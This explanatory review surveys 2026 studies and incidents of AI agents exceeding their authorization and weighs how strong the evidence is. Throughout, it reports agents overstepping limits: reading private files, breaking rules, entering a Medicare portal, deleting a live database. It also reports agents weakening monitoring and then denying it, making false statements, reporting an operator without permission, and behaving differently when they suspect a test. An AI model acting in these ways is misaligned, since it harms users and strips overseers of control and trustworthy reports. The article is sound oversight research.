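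Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. It also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol taking an unauthorized action in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

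Agents could overstep their authority whether or not they completed the task. They took an unauthorized action in 19.1% of completed runs. In one failed run, a user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before it could answer.

More reasoning hardly helped, as the agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. If most of these actions were slips, extra reasoning should have caught some of them. Perhaps the agents didn't think about the limits of their authorization, or used the extra reasoning to find reasons to go ahead.

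In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that current training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authorization.

They also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped. The 19.2% is closer to a rate for tempting situations than for everyday work. The true rate in those situations could be higher, since they counted only unauthorized actions they had listed in advance.

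### Whether asking first would help

Agents in this test could ask a simulated operator questions. They asked before completing the task in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mainly when the limit was easy to notice. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

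The simulated operator also refused every unauthorized action that an agent proposed, but real people approve some of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions in this group, and the participants had approved 133 of them when it asked.

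Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have approved an action because they liked the idea. An agent that gets permission before sending a thank-you note nobody requested has arguably not exceeded its authorization. But if people approve most of what an agent proposes, asking for permission shifts responsibility to the operator without preventing many of the agent's actions.

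### Whether agents know they are breaking a rule

An agent that reads a rule and then breaks it is harder to trust than one that breaks a rule because it isn't in the habit of checking. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried to tell these cases apart. In one experiment, three open models acted as customer service agents for an airline. In some versions, opening a reservation showed the agent whether the airline's policy allowed a particular action. Agents that had seen a refusal went against it in only one of 95 cases. Two thirds of the forbidden cancellations by gpt-oss, the worst offender, were of reservations it had never opened.

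Fayyazi and colleagues then placed the models at 99 points where other models had broken the airline's policy. Without intervention, gpt-oss broke the policy at 40% of these points and Gemma-4 at 15%. When the record showed that the agent had asked about the action and learned that it was forbidden, neither model broke the policy at any of the 99 points. For these agents, a mandatory check before each important action would probably prevent most violations.

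*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found less encouraging results in 97 office scenarios where an agent could not complete its job without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need a second signature from someone who is away. The best an agent could do was finish part of the work and report back. When the rule was in an internal document, 12 open models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. The average rose to 43.6% when the harness included an instruction to see the job through and sent the models back to work whenever they stopped.

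In 98.3% of the violations under this pressure, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent used any of the office's software. A second model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. When users stated the same rule in their request, the agents broke it far less often, in 4.7% of runs without the pressure and 8.5% with it.

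The two studies can both be right. The airline agents saw a decision about the exact action they were considering, whereas the office agents had to work out for themselves that a general rule applied, and obeying it meant leaving the job unfinished. Agents also seem to give more weight to an instruction from the user than to a rule in a file, although the user often has no authority to waive the rule.

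Stating limits explicitly helps, but it does not stop every model from overstepping. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overstepped when its instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same tasks without that statement. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a test in which agents could read a file but not edit it. With no stated rule, they bypassed the protection in about nine cases out of ten, perhaps because they took it for a fault. A written rule against bypassing the protection stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in 13 of 100 cases. In one, it acknowledged the rule as "a hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to work around it.

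Models that do well in one of these tests can do badly in another. GLM 5.3 had the highest rate of unauthorized actions in AuthorizationBench, but it broke rules in office documents least often of the 12 models, at a rate of 1.0% even under pressure. A developer who ran only the office test would have thought it exceptionally trustworthy.

### Authorization drift and capability

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that better models tended to be worse at staying within limits, so the problem may not shrink by itself as models improve. The paper uses "authorization drift" to mean an agent gradually expanding what it treats as permitted, without anyone telling it to. For instance, an agent drafting a follow-up email needs only the contact record in front of it, but might also search private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

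Cao and colleagues wrote 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and an unauthorized shortcut. Permitted steps return details that make the shortcut look useful, but nobody tells the agent to take it. Among 13 models, the most capable took unauthorized steps in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks and overstepped in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3% but completed only 27%.

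This pattern arises partly because weak agents don't get far enough to have a chance to overstep. Size alone doesn't explain it, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters overstepped about as often as one with 397 billion. Ministral 14B, a middling model, completed tasks without overstepping most often, in 63% of runs, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping, but all four of their models were capable, so there was little variation in ability to compare. Both studies suggest that an agent won't learn to respect limits just by getting better at its work, though neither shows that progress must make agents less obedient.

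Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, so its drift rates are also not estimates for ordinary use. They based the limits partly on unwritten professional norms, about which operators may disagree. In 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so most tasks did not force the agent to break a rule. But when people checked a sample of 20 tasks, they found a workable permitted route in only 70%.

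### METR's 44 incidents

Experiments that tempt agents to overstep can't show how often they do so in real use. Nobody has a reliable figure, because the known incidents are the ones that somebody noticed and made public. For example, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. The company called it misalignment and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases.

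The most careful collection comes from METR, which published 44 incidents with its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. (These are different from the 44 cases behind AuthorizationBench.) METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only actions that clearly went against the user's intention, so it leaves out simple misreadings. In 25 incidents the agent used some deception as well as overstepping, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

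Of these incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more. METR cannot rule out that companies failed to notice or report much worse incidents. METR's two scores measure how far an agent went and how hard its conduct was to discover, so an agent that lies to pass a test could get the same scores as one that lies to protect a lasting aim.

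### Sorting the record

Some of the most alarming headlines come from agents misreading their situation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models were supposed to attack a fictional company. Someone had mistakenly given them internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name. The break-in was illegal, but the models seem to have been trying to do what the testers wanted.

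An agent can also understand its instructions but misjudge the situation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 incidents that caused real harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agents did what the task called for but missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated orders to change nothing without permission. According to the report of the incident, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

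Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline and made a copy in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models ran the tests and wiped the live data in about half of the sessions, but never in the copy. In a further test, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models tested, while most of the harm still occurred with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. An agent that stops when told what an action will do probably didn't want to cause the damage.

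The best-known cases of agents exceeding their authorization come from OpenAI, which had published 19 incidents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of this only in September. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, treating the ability to enter as permission. They never entered it in 30 sessions when the reported cause was absent. The behaviour was therefore neither a rare accident nor limited to OpenAI's models.

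The UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, in which an agent invented identities to get malicious code approved, probably belongs here too. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents could use. The institute had switched off the developers' safety filters and, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) adds that a badly configured prompt made some agents believe the task had no solution.

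Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her explanation fits the hacking better than the invented identities, and some agents overstepped even though they could have completed the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds it worrying that several developers have the same problem despite billions of dollars in incentives to fix it.

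Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers actions its model Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, which again looks like exceeding authorization to finish a task. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a case that is harder to classify, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model may have taken the site for part of a test, or it may have been filling in whatever form it came across.

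These records contain fewer cases of agents serving someone other than their operator. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* describes a test in which Claude 4 reported its operator to regulators and the media without permission. The model's trained character is one plausible source of this behaviour. Some people would approve of it, but a company using an agent to do its accounts would want to know in advance whether the agent might report it.

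Fayyazi and colleagues describe a smaller case in which the motive is unclear. In the airline test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told a customer that a three-day-old booking was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund that the policy forbade. It may have been siding with the customer against the airline, or it may have got the dates wrong. The researchers point out that four models made such false statements before 26% of forbidden changes and before none of the permitted ones. But honest mistakes would produce much the same pattern, because an agent that mistakes a booking for a recent one will say it is recent and then cancel it.

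The known cases that most resemble an agent pursuing its own aim involve monitoring. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. An agent might weaken monitoring because it has a harmful aim, or only to finish a job that the monitoring kept interrupting.

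| Case | Most likely reason | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Misreading, here of the situation | Whether the original agent knew the tests used live data |
| Break-in at a real company's website | Misreading | Whether the models saw signs that the site was real |
| Medicare portal | Exceeding authorization | Whether the agent knew the area was off limits |
| False identities in the UK test | Exceeding authorization | How much the permissive conditions contributed |
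| Report to regulators and the media | Serving a third party | Whether the agent would do this outside a test |
| False tip to the police | Unknown | What the agent thought the website was |
| Weakened monitoring at OpenAI | Unknown | Whether the agents would do it when it didn't help their task |

None of these cases establishes that an agent had a harmful aim of its own, and most have a simpler explanation. This is evidence against the claim that such aims are already common and easy to see. It is much weaker evidence that they don't exist, because an agent with a lasting aim and some patience would avoid behaviour that would be reported as an incident.

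### What METR could vouch for

Developers therefore need to show that their models lack such aims, or at least could not act on them. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because it judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

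METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An assurance based on limited capabilities lasts only until the models improve, because it gives no evidence about how a more capable model would behave. Anthropic would need separate evidence about its models' aims before they became capable enough for those aims to matter.

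### When a model suspects a test

Most of that evidence comes from tests, which models now often recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility could behave differently as a result, though it may not.

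Bayes' rule shows why this weakens the evidence. Let a be the probability, before a test, that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and let q be the chance that a model with such an aim would pass. If a model without one always passes, then after a pass

P(hidden aim) = a × q / (a × q + 1 − a)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden aim would pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the probability to about 2%. If it would recognise the test and pass 98% of the time, a pass reduces the probability only to 9.8%. Repeating the test helps if the model sometimes fails to recognise it, but a hundred tests with the same giveaway may provide little more evidence than one.

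A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, which makes it look worse than it is. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* records three intrusions by Google's Gemini, which stopped each time it recognised that its target was real. Testers therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that every result makes the model look better than it is.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour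 harder to predict.

The improvement may still be real. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same, 3.3%, while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested, so suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would also help to know how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test during ordinary work. If it were just as suspicious then, it could not save its bad behaviour for when it is unwatched. If it rarely suspected a test then, its test results would be much less informative.

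Testing would be imperfect even if models could not detect it. In Lee and colleagues' study, pressure to finish the job made models break rules stated in documents about a third more often, so tests run only without that pressure would have underestimated the problem.

### Evidence that would be stronger

Real work is the obvious place to look, provided the agent cannot alter the record of what it did. A developer could have people and other models review a random sample of actions. If reviewers find no serious violation in n independent actions and would have recognised one, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

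3 / n

Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 reviewed actions. Even that many would not cover rare opportunities. An agent that books travel all day may never have a chance to gain control of anything important, so its good record is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

Developers can stage such opportunities within real work, but the staged events have to be convincing and harmless. They can also check how reliable a passing result is by running the same tests on models in which they have deliberately planted aims, although a planted aim may be easier to detect than one that arose on its own.

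Explaining why agents misbehaved in the past would help more than listing more incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then retrain a model without the part of its training they suspected of causing the misconduct and see whether the misconduct disappeared.

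Suppose the developer removed all the training on impossible tasks. If the new model stopped breaking into portals, and suspected a test no more often than the old one did, the developer would have good evidence that the break-ins were a trained habit of persistence. If the new model kept breaking in, even when this did nothing for its task, the developer would have much more reason to suspect that the model had an aim of its own.
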